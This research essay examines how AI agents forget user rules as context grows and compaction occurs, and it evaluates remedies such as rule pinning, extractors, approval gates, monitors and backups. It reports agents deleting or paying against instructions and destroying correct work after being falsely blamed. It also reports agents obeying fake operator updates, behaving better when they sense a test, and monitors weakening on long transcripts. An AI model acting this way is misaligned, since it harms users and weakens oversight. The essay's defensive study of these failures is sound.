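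| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 |
| 2% and 8% | 200 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,820 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 |

The experiment would need far fewer runs if it used a decision that tempted the agent more strongly to act carelessly. If the agent deletes without asking in 20% of short runs, 80 runs per condition can reveal a doubling to 40%. But those rates wouldn't show how often accidents happen in ordinary use, and context growth that doubles a 20% rate might not double a 0.2% rate.

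Published advice on how many runs to use can mislead here, because the outcome of a single decision to delete or ask varies far more from run to run than an average score over many tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement, but this assumes that scores vary by only about 1.5 points from run to run, as such an average might.

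The formula also assumes that runs are independent. In the mailbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, five sessions started from each summary. If m runs share a starting point and their outcomes have a correlation of r, the effective sample is smaller by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 sessions in groups of five would give about as much information as 33 independent ones. Collecting more scenarios and summaries is usually better than repeating a few of them many times.

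Researchers can recover some precision by using the same scenarios in every condition. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which sets out a benchmark for agents that operate networks, replays the same faults in each condition and applies McNemar's test, which analyses the cases where only one condition led to damage. This keeps differences in scenario difficulty from obscuring the comparison.

An experiment with no accidents doesn't show that the true accident rate is zero. By the "rule of three", zero events in n runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, so 100 runs without an accident can't rule out a rate near 3%. In one test in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), an event with a known probability of 1 in 70 never occurred in 256 runs. Resampling those runs, a common way to estimate uncertainty, would produce zero every time. A Wilson interval, which works better near zero, extended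 to 1.48% and so included the true rate of 1.43%.

Comparing two low rates is harder still. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test with 520 prompts and no harmful results. That outcome is 77% as likely if the true harm rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates. By the paper's formula, the test would need about 6,000 prompts, all with harmless results, for the outcome to be one-twentieth as likely at 0.1% as at 0.05%.

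### Separating tokens, steps and compactions

The five histories compare a few fixed situations. To learn how risk changes over a whole run, researchers could record every consequential action and fit a logistic regression:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b₁ × log₂(tokens) + b₂ × steps + b₃ × compactions + terms for the task and the kind of action

Here p is the per-action risk, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of an accident. Each doubling of the context multiplies the odds by e^b₁, and each compaction multiplies them by e^b₃. If researchers exclude the actions after each run's first accident, the model becomes a hazard model, which estimates the risk of a first accident among runs that haven't had one yet. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this kind of model to study when agents first make a claim that ends their run.

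Suppose b₁ is 0.2, b₂ is zero and b₃ is 0.5, and the mailbox agent starts with a risk of 0.1% at 15,000 tokens. By the end of the run it has 120,000 tokens in context, which is three doublings, and has been through two compactions. The longer context multiplies its odds by 1.8 and the compactions multiply them by 2.7, so its risk rises to about 0.5%.

In ordinary runs, these quantities grow together too closely for the model to separate their effects. Researchers should therefore vary them on purpose, for example by randomly assigning each run a compaction threshold, so that some runs have compacted twice by step 100 and others not at all. The way they add tokens can also affect the result. At turn 5 of Gamage's experiment, contexts averaged 12,623 tokens with the extra cloud tools and 2,639 without them, so the effect attributed to tokens may partly be an effect of those tools.

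Researchers could refit the model with a term for whether the rule is still in the context. If the effect of compaction nearly disappears, constraint loss probably explains most of it. If the effect remains, state loss becomes a more likely explanation.

Fitting the statistical model also requires enough accidents. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per estimated coefficient, so the 34 serious flags in OpenAI's simulation of Astra would support about three coefficients. That would be enough to include tokens, steps and compactions, but not differences between tasks.

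Running each task more than once can show how much success rates differ between tasks. If an agent succeeds half the time on every task, two independent runs of a task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao proves that, under certain assumptions, the results of repeated runs can reveal whether the hazard rate rises within a task. One assumption is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one, but Zhao's experiments, described earlier, contradict this.

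### Using deployment logs

Companies that run agents could apply the same model to their logs. For each consequential action, they would record the number of tokens, steps and compactions so far, the kind of action, its reversibility class and whether the user's rule was still in the context. They could then calculate the risk per action at each context length.

Agents tend to take their riskiest actions late in a run, so a study should compare the same kind of action, such as deletions, in the same kind of job at different context lengths.

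Researchers should also count near misses, but record them separately. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 when they should have held back, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them. Counting only completed transfers would class these attempts as harmless. In real use, an approval gate or a failed command might also stop an action. Near misses could give researchers many more events to analyse, but someone has to check a sample of them, because a user who rejects a deletion may just have changed their mind.

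A company can use logs to check whether accidents are more common in long contexts, but not to establish why. Forking can help find the cause by applying the five-history experiment to real work. The company could take thousands of moments just before an agent deleted, sent or paid something, then regenerate each decision with the full context, with most of the old material removed, and with a summary in place of the old material.

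It would probably still miss very rare accidents. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest deliberately sampling riskier cases more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. If researchers sampled long contexts 20 times as often as others, each long-context result would count one twentieth as much towards the overall rate.

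### What could distort the results

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked a GPT-5.2 model to say which transcripts came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated conversations built from real ones.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the comparison between histories as well as the overall rate. A short, invented scenario may look more like a test than the same decision after hours of real work. If this makes the agent more careful in the short version, the difference will look like dilution. Padding may also look like a test, since no real user pastes 150,000 tokens of neutral text into a mailbox job. Researchers should therefore measure how often the agent suspects a test after each kind of history.

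Results from one harness may not apply to another, even with the same model. *Governance Decay* tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the context-management tools of several agent frameworks, in 20 runs each. The model broke the rules in 65% of runs with LangGraph, 95% with LangMem and 100% with AutoGen, which drops the oldest messages. The results for the short and full histories should carry over better to other harnesses, since they don't depend on how the harness compacts.

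More runs won't fix a poor choice of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that they can narrow the uncertainty around the wrong population. Ten thousand runs of the mailbox decision would give a precise result for deleting promotional mail, but the agent might be much more or much less careful with payments.

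## What keeps rules in force through a long run?

The most direct remedy is to store rules separately and put them back after compaction, so that compaction can't remove them. Other remedies improve the summary, postpone compaction or let the agent recover what the summary left out, but these depend more on the model identifying what matters.

### Pinning

A harness can pin rules by keeping them in a store that compaction doesn't touch. After each compaction, it copies them word for word into the new context and checks that they are there. *Governance Decay* describes a test of pinning on the ConstraintRot tasks, where ordinary compaction had led seven models to break rules in 30% of runs. With pinning, the models broke no rules, and five of the models also broke none in a larger set of 270 runs. By the rule of three, the true violation rate could still be about 1%.

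The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. It didn't make the agents refuse legitimate work either. With pinning, three models completed 99% of permitted versions of the tasks, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something under the spending limit, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full, uncompacted history. A warning to treat tool results as untrusted data left violations at 43%, about the same as with no defence, because it couldn't restore a rule that the summary had already dropped.

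Pinning works only for rules the harness can quote. A remark such as "My accountant is still working on last year's return" only implies a rule, so there may be nothing to pin.

Keeping a rule's exact wording can also fail. "Leave those alone until Friday" is useless once the message that explains "those" has gone. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls it misbinding when the text of a rule survives but no longer applies to the right thing. Misbinding was the least common of the failures Santos-Grueiro looked for, but a harness that pins whatever the user typed has no protection against it.

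A company with hundreds of policies may also have more rules than fit in the space reserved for them. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases designed to strain that space. In 25 of them, the agent with ordinary pinning continued without some of the relevant rules and gave no warning. Checking beforehand that the whole set fits, and stopping if it doesn't, eliminated these silent failures. The agent instead stopped in all 25 cases, which is safe but frustrating for a user who expected the task to be finished.

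An incomplete set of rules doesn't always lead to an accident. In a separate check, Santos-Grueiro gave five models neutral requests that didn't call for anything forbidden. None of the 90 runs produced an unsafe proposal, even though some of the contexts had missing or damaged rules.

Finally, pinned rules have to be changeable, so someone could try to replace them with a fake update. Violations rose from 0% to 17% when a recent message was made to look like a policy update from the operator that replaced the pinned rules. Labelling the rules as impossible to override lowered this to 10%, but with 60 runs per condition the difference could be due to chance. Keeping the rules on a separate settings page that only the user can edit would be safer than letting the model judge which messages are genuine.

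### Finding the rules to pin

Each ConstraintRot task states its rule in a separate turn, so the test doesn't show whether a harness could pick rules out of an ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues built an extractor for this. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, looks for instructions meant to last. It also receives the agent's previous message, to work out what phrases like "do that going forward" refer to, and the existing list of rules, to avoid adding duplicates. It writes each new rule as one sentence, and the harness adds the list after the summary at every compaction.

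These are the averages over the compaction methods they tested:

| Type of history | Rules kept in the summary | Rules kept in the extractor's list | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The compliance test offered two answers, so 54% is little better than guessing. With the list added, compliance came within about two points of the rate when the model received the original rule.

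The extractor's task is easier than the summariser's because it processes so little text. The tool-using histories averaged nine user messages in 100,000 tokens, and the research histories had one. The extractor took at most 13 seconds even on the chats, which averaged 257 user messages. Because it ignores tool results, an email can't add a rule to the list, but the extractor will also miss a genuine company policy that the agent reads in a document.

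Real instructions may be harder to extract than the planted rules, which by default began with "For the rest of this session" and so were clearly meant to last. The extractor is prompted to consider whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later, and to discard doubtful cases and instructions for the current task. It might discard "Leave anything from my accountant alone" because that could apply only to the current tidying job. But the agent may compact its context several times before the job ends, so the rule could be lost while it is still needed.

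The extractor also did worst on rules about what the agent may do, such as waiting for approval before sending a message. It kept 88% of these on average and 83% in the chats, compared with 97% of preferences such as using metric units. Pinning can't protect rules the extractor misses. And because the extractor only adds to the list, a user who lowers a spending limit from $500 to $100 could end up with both limits in force.

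A simpler option is to keep every user message word for word. This would preserve rules that an extractor fails to recognise. It uses few tokens when the user says as little as in the research example from the first section, but many when users talk a lot or paste in long documents.

### Where the rule is and which turns survive

Compaction already leaves some parts of the context intact. In *Governance Decay*, three models received the same rules through different channels. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. The rate did not change when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserves.

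That result is almost true by construction, but it is useful to developers, who can put their own rules in the system message. Chat users usually can't, but a developer could give them a box for lasting rules and copy its contents there.

The choice of turns to keep also matters. Keeping only recent turns led to violations in 38% of runs, compared with 36% for hierarchical summaries and 26% for ordinary summaries. Keeping the oldest turn along with the recent ones led to no violations.

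When a harness keeps only part of the history, a rule survives only if it is in that part. Santos-Grueiro took real agent histories from AutoGen, placed a rule in an early message and calculated whether it would survive as the history outgrew the space available. AutoGen's method of keeping the beginning and end preserved the rule in 43% of cases when the history would have filled half the space, and in none when it was three times too long. Rules in protected system messages survived throughout. The ConstraintRot rule came at the start, which may explain why keeping the oldest turn worked so well there. Users often add rules halfway through a job, and keeping the first turn does not preserve them.

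Santos-Grueiro had to increase the pressure artificially because none of the original histories came close to filling the space. These figures therefore show how the methods fail, not how often users run into the problem.

### Repeating the rule

Pinning restores a rule after compaction. A reminder can also help before compaction, when the rule is still in the context but far back. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, a reminder prevented most of the extra violations that followed long conversations.

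Wang and colleagues found an even larger contrast with two smaller models. Placing a rule near the start of a 100,000-token history barely improved compliance. Qwen3-30B chose the compliant answer 45.7% of the time with the rule and 44.5% without it, while Gemma 4 E4B did so 39.3% and 37.9% of the time. When the rule came after a summary, just before the question, both models complied more than 99% of the time. The summary also made the context far shorter, so the rule's position may not account for the whole gain.

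Gamage's suggestion of repeating rules before an agent reaches its "safe turn depth" is therefore sensible, if developers define that depth much more strictly than Gamage does. One reminder may not last, though, since the models Canaverde and colleagues tested often lapsed sooner when a rule came late in a conversation. Reminders use few tokens, so a harness could repeat the deletion rule each time the agent is about to use the deletion tool.

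### Removing less and saving more

Tool results fill most of a long context, so clearing the old ones frees a lot of space and leaves the user's messages intact. Salle and colleagues tested a version that kept about 40,000 tokens of recent results. On the paper-replication benchmark, all the models scored about as well with this method as with ordinary summaries.

They didn't report whether this preserved more rules. Clearing should help for a while, but their version still summarised everything once clearing no longer freed enough space, so rules could still be lost later. They also cite an earlier comparison, on shorter coding tasks, in which hiding old tool results solved as many problems as summarising did and cost less. Both methods always kept the original task prompt, so neither could have lost a rule stated there.

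Saving the full history to a file is a weaker safeguard. The agent can recover any rule from the file, but if it has forgotten a rule, it has no particular reason to look for it. The file can also lower performance. When Salle and colleagues tried this, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper-replication tasks fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, while the scores of the two models with larger context windows barely changed.

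Training can also help a model keep following rules. OpenAI's long-running model stayed aligned for longer after OpenAI trained it to remember instructions, as described earlier, and the large differences between models' summaries suggest plenty of room for improvement. Some developers train a separate model to write summaries, and they could penalise it for every rule it drops. Training can't teach a model a rule that a user invents afterwards, but it can make the model better at keeping that rule in the context, or more inclined to ask when it has no rule to go by.

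### What current products preserve

Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw all protect some instructions and leave others to the summary. Anthropic documents Claude Code's behaviour in the most detail:

| Where the rule is written | What happens after compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | It stays unchanged |
| `CLAUDE.md`, the instruction file in the project's main folder | Claude Code reloads it from disk |
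| An instruction file in a subfolder, or a rule limited to certain files | It is absent until the agent opens a matching file again |
| A skill, a set of instructions for a particular kind of task | Claude Code reloads up to 5,000 tokens per skill and 25,000 in total |
| The user's chat messages | They survive only if the summary includes them |

The third row could matter for deletions. According to Anthropic, a rule limited to certain files loads when the agent reads, writes or edits one of them, including when it views one with a shell command. Anthropic doesn't list deleting the whole folder as a trigger, so after compaction an agent might delete the folder without seeing the rule that protects it. Anthropic advises putting any rule that must survive in the main `CLAUDE.md`, but it also recommends keeping that file under 200 lines because agents follow longer files less reliably. Users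 who start compaction by hand can also tell Claude Code what to focus on in the summary.

Codex is harder to inspect. OpenAI changed it in February 2026 to refresh the developer's instructions after compaction. According to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, Codex also puts the user's pending request back into the new context when compaction happens mid-turn. If the mailbox's owner gave all the instructions in one message and then left, the rule about deleting would stay in context while that request was pending. Once the owner wrote "keep going", that new message would replace the first as the pending request, and the rule would remain only if the compacted history included it.

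With OpenAI-hosted models, users can't read that history because of the encryption described earlier, and they can't easily change how Codex produces it. According to Vaughan's *The Compaction Cliff* (2026), users can supply a file with their own compaction prompt, but Codex ignores it when using these models.

OpenClaw keeps recent messages intact and the full history on disk. Before compacting, it reminds the agent to save important notes to memory files. The agent may still omit a rule, because it has to recognise that the rule is important, just as it does when it writes a summary. The documentation's claim that the reminder "prevents context loss" is therefore too strong. OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026) already described an automatic save of this kind in January, the month before Summer Yue's accident, but it is unknown whether the save ran in her session.

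Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` offer better protection because OpenClaw loads them from disk at the start of every session. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a third-party guide, recommends using that file to tell the agent to search its memory before acting. This partly solves the problem with saved histories, because the instruction to search remains even if the rule is lost. Putting a single important rule directly in the file is simpler, but the user then has to remember to remove it when the job is done.

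### Rules that agents see and still break

These remedies all aim to show the model the relevant rule when it applies, but an agent can still disobey it, as some did in the mailbox and ProgramBench experiments. Even a small failure rate adds up over a long run. With the extractor's list in the context, models still chose the forbidden answer about 4% of the time in the tool-using histories. If an agent failed that often at each of 20 decisions about deleting, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful deletion would be about 56%. The real figure could differ, since real decisions may be easier or harder than the test questions. Still, a compliance rate that is high enough for a rule about writing style can be far too low for a rule about permanent deletion.

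Anthropic's documentation describes `CLAUDE.md` as "context, not enforced configuration". If users need to block an action regardless of what the model decides, Anthropic tells them to use a hook, a script that runs before the tool call and can stop it.

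## Should approval requirements tighten as context accumulates?

A hook can require approval for every permanent deletion from the first step of a run, or only after 100,000 tokens or a compaction. Starting at the first step interrupts the user more often, but waiting may let a careless deletion through before the checks begin. The choice depends on how the risk of an action compares with the disruption of asking about it.

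### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the per-action risk, L the loss if the action is a mistake, d the chance that the approver catches the mistake, and c the cost of asking, including any delay. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, some mistakes still get through, so the expected cost is p × L × (1 − d) + c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

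p × L × d > c

Suppose the mailbox's owner catches every mistake (d = 1), each question costs $5 of their time, and p rises from 0.2% early in the run to 1% late in it. The losses below are invented:

| Action | Loss if mistaken | Expected loss early | Expected loss late | When to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete expired coupons | $20 | $0.04 | $0.20 | Never |
| Delete an old client's messages | $1,500 | $3 | $15 | Only late in the run |
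| Pay a large invoice | $10,000 | $20 | $100 | From the start |

The agent should always ask when the possible loss is above $2,500 and never when it is below $500, so the rise in risk changes the decision only between those figures. A fivefold rise in p always affects a fivefold range of losses, which is narrow when an agent's mistakes can do anything from wasting a few cents to destroying a company's database.

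The agent may also be able to find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search before it asks a person. The higher the cost of asking, the more failed searches the agent should tolerate before it asks. In one example, the agent should ask at once if the cost is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if the cost is 8, and after six if the cost is 60.

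Sometimes the agent should do nothing. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that stored a shipping address 60 days ago. It can send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, and should not ship if it can't. They prove that as the possible loss grows, the best choice can change from acting to checking first, and then to declining without a check, because an unreliable check can't make an action safe enough when the possible loss is very large. In their tests, a gate that adjusted to the possible loss spent 33.9% less on checks than a static one. Neither gate approved a harmful action by their main measure, though a broader measure put harm at about 7% for both. This is good evidence for adapting a gate to the action, but it doesn't show that the gate should adapt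 to the length of the context.

### Tightening as the token count rises

A gate based on token count is easy to build because the harness already counts tokens, and it makes sense if dilution raises p. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule in 1.0% of runs after a short conversation and 12.4% after a long one. If the approver is perfect and each question costs $5, that rise would lower the smallest loss worth asking about from $500 to about $40. Many ordinary mistakes cost between those two amounts.

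In the same experiment, repeating the rule brought the rate back to 1.0%, which suggests a less disruptive remedy than stricter approval requirements. A harness can repeat the rule without interrupting anyone, so stricter requirements are useful only for the risk that remains.

The right threshold would also differ between models. In Gamage's tests, Mistral Large 3 was already breaking the bullet-point rule at turn 5, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule at any depth. A shared threshold would come too late for Mistral and interrupt Gemma's users needlessly. Developers could measure a threshold for each model, but they would need far more data than Gamage collected. Most of those results come from 30 trials per model at each depth, and even 30 trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of about 10%.

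A more serious problem is that compaction reduces the number of tokens in context. In the mailbox run from the first section, the count drops from 180,000 to 8,000, so the gate would relax just when the summary might have lost the rule about deleting. Ying and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the danger comes from leaving out the limits on the agent's authority, not from shortening the context itself. A developer could instead count every token since the start of the run, but then the gate would stay strict even after the user had restated every rule, and one huge attachment could trigger it as easily as hours of work.

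*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human approval to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, then relaxing it as agents demonstrate reliability. Relaxing approval is sensible if the evidence of reliability comes from many runs of the same kind. It would be a mistake within one run of the mailbox agent, because archiving 2,000 newsletters correctly is little evidence that the agent will ask before deleting something.

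### Tightening after a compaction

Compaction is a better trigger for stricter approval than a token count because it can remove a rule from the context entirely. In the mailbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, 13 of 100 sessions still had deletions when the rule was restated after compaction. An attentive approver could have stopped those deletions, so an approval gate can add protection even when the harness keeps the user's rules in context.

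However, most compactions do little damage. Min and colleagues found that only 11 of 197 lowered the agent's success rate by more than 50 percentage points. A harness also has no easy way to detect when it can safely relax the gate, because a missing rule doesn't come back on its own. At the lowest threshold Salle and colleagues tested, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run. In runs like these, a gate that stays strict after the first compaction would be strict most of the time, so the developer might as well make it strict from the start.

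Asking one question after each compaction could work better. The harness would show the owner the rules and approvals that the agent is treating as still in force, along with its next consequential steps. The owner could then restore a lost rule or correct a false approval before the agent takes those steps. Suppose the agent is about to make 20 deletions, each with a possible loss of $100. Even at the higher risk of 1%, asking about each deletion would cost $5 to avoid an expected loss of $1. But a single $5 question that lowered the risk of all 20 to 0.2% would reduce the total expected loss by $16.

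Some evidence suggests that people examine this kind of question more carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to run individual actions. People may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, so this doesn't prove that they would notice a missing rule.

Other events, such as a crash, can also justify more caution. Trofimov and Novikov estimated that when a crash left a job half done, the agent's next actions caused harm in about a quarter of cases. If asking an attentive approver cost $5, asking at that point would save money on average as long as the average loss from harm was more than $20.

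Claude Code already has a trigger of this kind. In auto mode, an automatic check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions, but the harness returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Three consecutive blocks are a reasonable sign of trouble. Reaching 20 partly reflects the session's length, because even a harmless run will accumulate some false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, at which a harmless run would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 tool calls on average.

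### Gating by type of action

A harness can also require approval throughout the run for permanent deletions, emails to outside recipients and large payments, perhaps using the reversibility classes described earlier. This works whether or not the agent remembers the user's rules, so nobody has to predict when dilution or constraint loss will begin.

The rule has to be in the harness's settings, though. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that the automatic check enforces an instruction such as "don't push until I review" if the user types it into the chat, but that compaction can remove the message. The check can then lose the rule at the same time as the agent. A settings rule that requires approval for a specific action always produces a prompt, and one that forbids the action always blocks it.

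The best test of such a gate comes from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026), a study of agents falsely blamed for a problem. In each of its 365 tasks, an agent's finished work was correct, but a message, document or misleading symptom then suggested that the work had caused a fault. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error, and removing the setting would have disabled secure connections. The agent couldn't tell from the available information whether its work was at fault, so it should have left the work alone and asked for more evidence.

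Across 14 models in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Mao and colleagues then tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, using four harnesses. These are the combined results:

| Safeguard | Runs with damage to correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| A written rule requiring new evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% |
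| A gate on all irreversible actions | 11.9% |
| The same gate, active only after warning signs in the transcript | 10.8% |

The gate blocked a destructive action until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or a user confirmed the action again. In some settings, it prevented damage more reliably than the written rule. For Sol in Codex, the rule cut the share of runs with damage from 49.9% to 31.7%, while the gate cut it to 16.7%. But for MiniMax-M3 in Claude Code, the rule worked better than the gate.

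This is good evidence that a gate can prevent damage even when the agent has accepted a false claim. It can't show whether the gate should tighten during a run, because Mao and colleagues did not vary the context length. They also did not report the number of prompts. Every accusation was false, so a gate that blocked all destructive actions would have scored perfectly, no matter how much useful work it prevented elsewhere.

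In some of the study's tasks, the agent took over finished work with saved notes, much as it would after a compaction. In others, it had just done the work itself. Across the 14 models, agents damaged the work in 34.6% of the tasks with notes and 38.5% of the others. This suggests that working from notes didn't make them more destructive, though the two groups contained different tasks.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also measured how its gate affected legitimate work. The gate pauses an agent that lacks a necessary input, can't confirm an important fact or has no approval for a serious commitment. In 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, while usability on authorised actions was between 75% and 92%. All three conditions can arise at any context length, but they may be more common after a poor summary. If so, a gate based on missing information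 would pause the agent more often in those cases, without counting tokens.

### Watching the whole run

An approval gate that checks actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence in which each step looks acceptable. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

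Requiring approval when a monitor detects warning signs has a clear advantage over a gate based on length, because a long run without warning signs needs no extra approvals. It could also help with constraint loss. A monitor that receives the full transcript still has the user's original rule, even if the agent is working from a summary that omits it.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had previously misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions than the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity. But OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates. False alarms were evidently a concern, because OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and then tuned it to interrupt people less often.

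Monitors can have trouble with long transcripts too. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors and found that two became much less accurate as transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, although both did well on short ones. The other five held steady or improved. A developer therefore has to test a monitor at the transcript lengths it will encounter. The monitor also has to pause the run before an irreversible action takes effect, such as the mailbox agent emptying the trash.

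### Approval fatigue

The main objection to a stricter gate is that people stop reading its prompts. If they do, d falls as the run goes on, and adding more prompts may do little good.

In a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more approval requests.

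The table shows the smallest loss that justifies a $5 question at each of these detection rates:

| Per-action risk | Approver catches everything | Approver catches 17% | Approver catches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2,500 | $14,700 | $50,000 |
| 1% | $500 | $2,900 | $10,000 |

If the risk rises from 0.2% to 1% while the approver's detection rate falls from 17% to 5%, the threshold drops only from $14,700 to $10,000. If the risk only doubles, with the same fall in detection, the threshold rises to $25,000, so questions become less useful later in the run even though the agent has become more dangerous. Requiring more approvals as the run gets longer could make this worse by adding prompts when people are paying least attention.

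These detection rates may be lower than they would be in real work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving a bad command. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automatic check.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time and clicking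 through familiar prompts.

People were approving requests without reading or understanding them long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that few people read or understand the permission screens that appear when they install an app, and that they tend to accept consent forms that resemble familiar boilerplate. How well a warning works depends strongly on its design. An agent's action can be even harder to judge, because the information needed may be elsewhere in the run.

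An approval request should therefore be rare and specific. A mailbox's owner learns much more from "Permanently delete these 200 messages, including 14 from your accountant? There is no backup" than from the name of a tool. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user can recover from an action. Developers can also remove prompts that serve little purpose. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when it automatically approved actions confined to a sandbox.

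An automatic check can review many of the remaining actions without asking anyone. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. One likely reason is that the check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the tool outputs, which make up most of a long context.

The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Adding routine human approval would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do much better with a few well-designed questions than with a long series of routine ones, but this experiment didn't test that.

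An automatic check also costs much less. If it flags 0.4% of harmless actions and each false alarm costs $5, the average cost is about two cents per action. Even with p at 0.2%, the check would be worth using for losses above roughly $12, ignoring the small cost of running the model. A developer could leave it on for the whole run.

The check still makes serious mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. It could make the same mistake if the mailbox's owner approved one batch of deletions and the agent then tried to delete another. Anthropic doesn't recommend the check as a replacement for careful human review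 of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Making mistakes cheaper

Backups and delayed deletion lower L without adding questions. They work whether p is constant or rising, so the developer doesn't need to know how much context growth affects the agent.

Suppose the agent wants to delete the old client's messages, and a mistaken deletion could lose the owner $1,500. The harness could instead move them for 30 days to a folder that the agent can't empty. If restoring them takes $20 of the owner's time, and there is a 5% chance that nobody notices the mistake within 30 days, the expected loss from a mistaken deletion falls to about $95. Even with a 1% chance that each deletion is a mistake, the expected loss is less than a dollar per deletion, so the agent no longer needs to ask.

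The harness can also hold outgoing emails for an hour so the owner can review 20 of them together instead of answering 20 separate prompts. This only helps if the owner looks at them, and an hour may be too long to hold an urgent reply.

Backups can't help with every action, and the harness must treat an action as having no backup unless it first confirms that one exists. In the recorded runs analysed in *Can You Undo It?*, only 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for a simulated backup. Backups would have removed just one of 1,904 approval prompts from the harmless runs. A mailbox agent that mostly deletes messages would probably benefit far more from backups.

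### Testing a tightening rule

A gate that asks more questions will usually prevent more harm, so a comparison with a looser gate can't show that the extra questions came at the right time. The fair comparison is with a fixed gate that produces the same number of prompts. These invented results show why:

| Gate | Prompts per 1,000 runs | Harm per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gate | 2,000 | $40,000 |
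| Fixed gate plus extra questions late in the run | 3,000 | $28,000 |
| Fixed gate that covers more actions throughout | 3,000 | $30,000 |

Under the tightening rule, the extra late questions prevented $12 of harm per question, which is more than their $5 cost. Asking the same number of extra questions throughout the run prevented $10 per question, so only $2 of the benefit came from asking late.

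The same recorded runs partly provide such a test. One gate required approval before every action that changed something. Another also became stricter about sending data outside once the agent had read any data. The first covered 18 of 29 harmful actions caused by attacks, and the second covered all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter gate needed 1,904 approval prompts, only nine more than the first. This tightening was efficient because it was triggered by reading data, which is what makes a leak possible. But all 11 extra actions the second gate caught depended on treating a web request as a possible leak, and the tests involved deliberate attacks on an old model. Nobody answered the prompts, so the results show which actions the gates would have held for approval, not how much harm people would have prevented.

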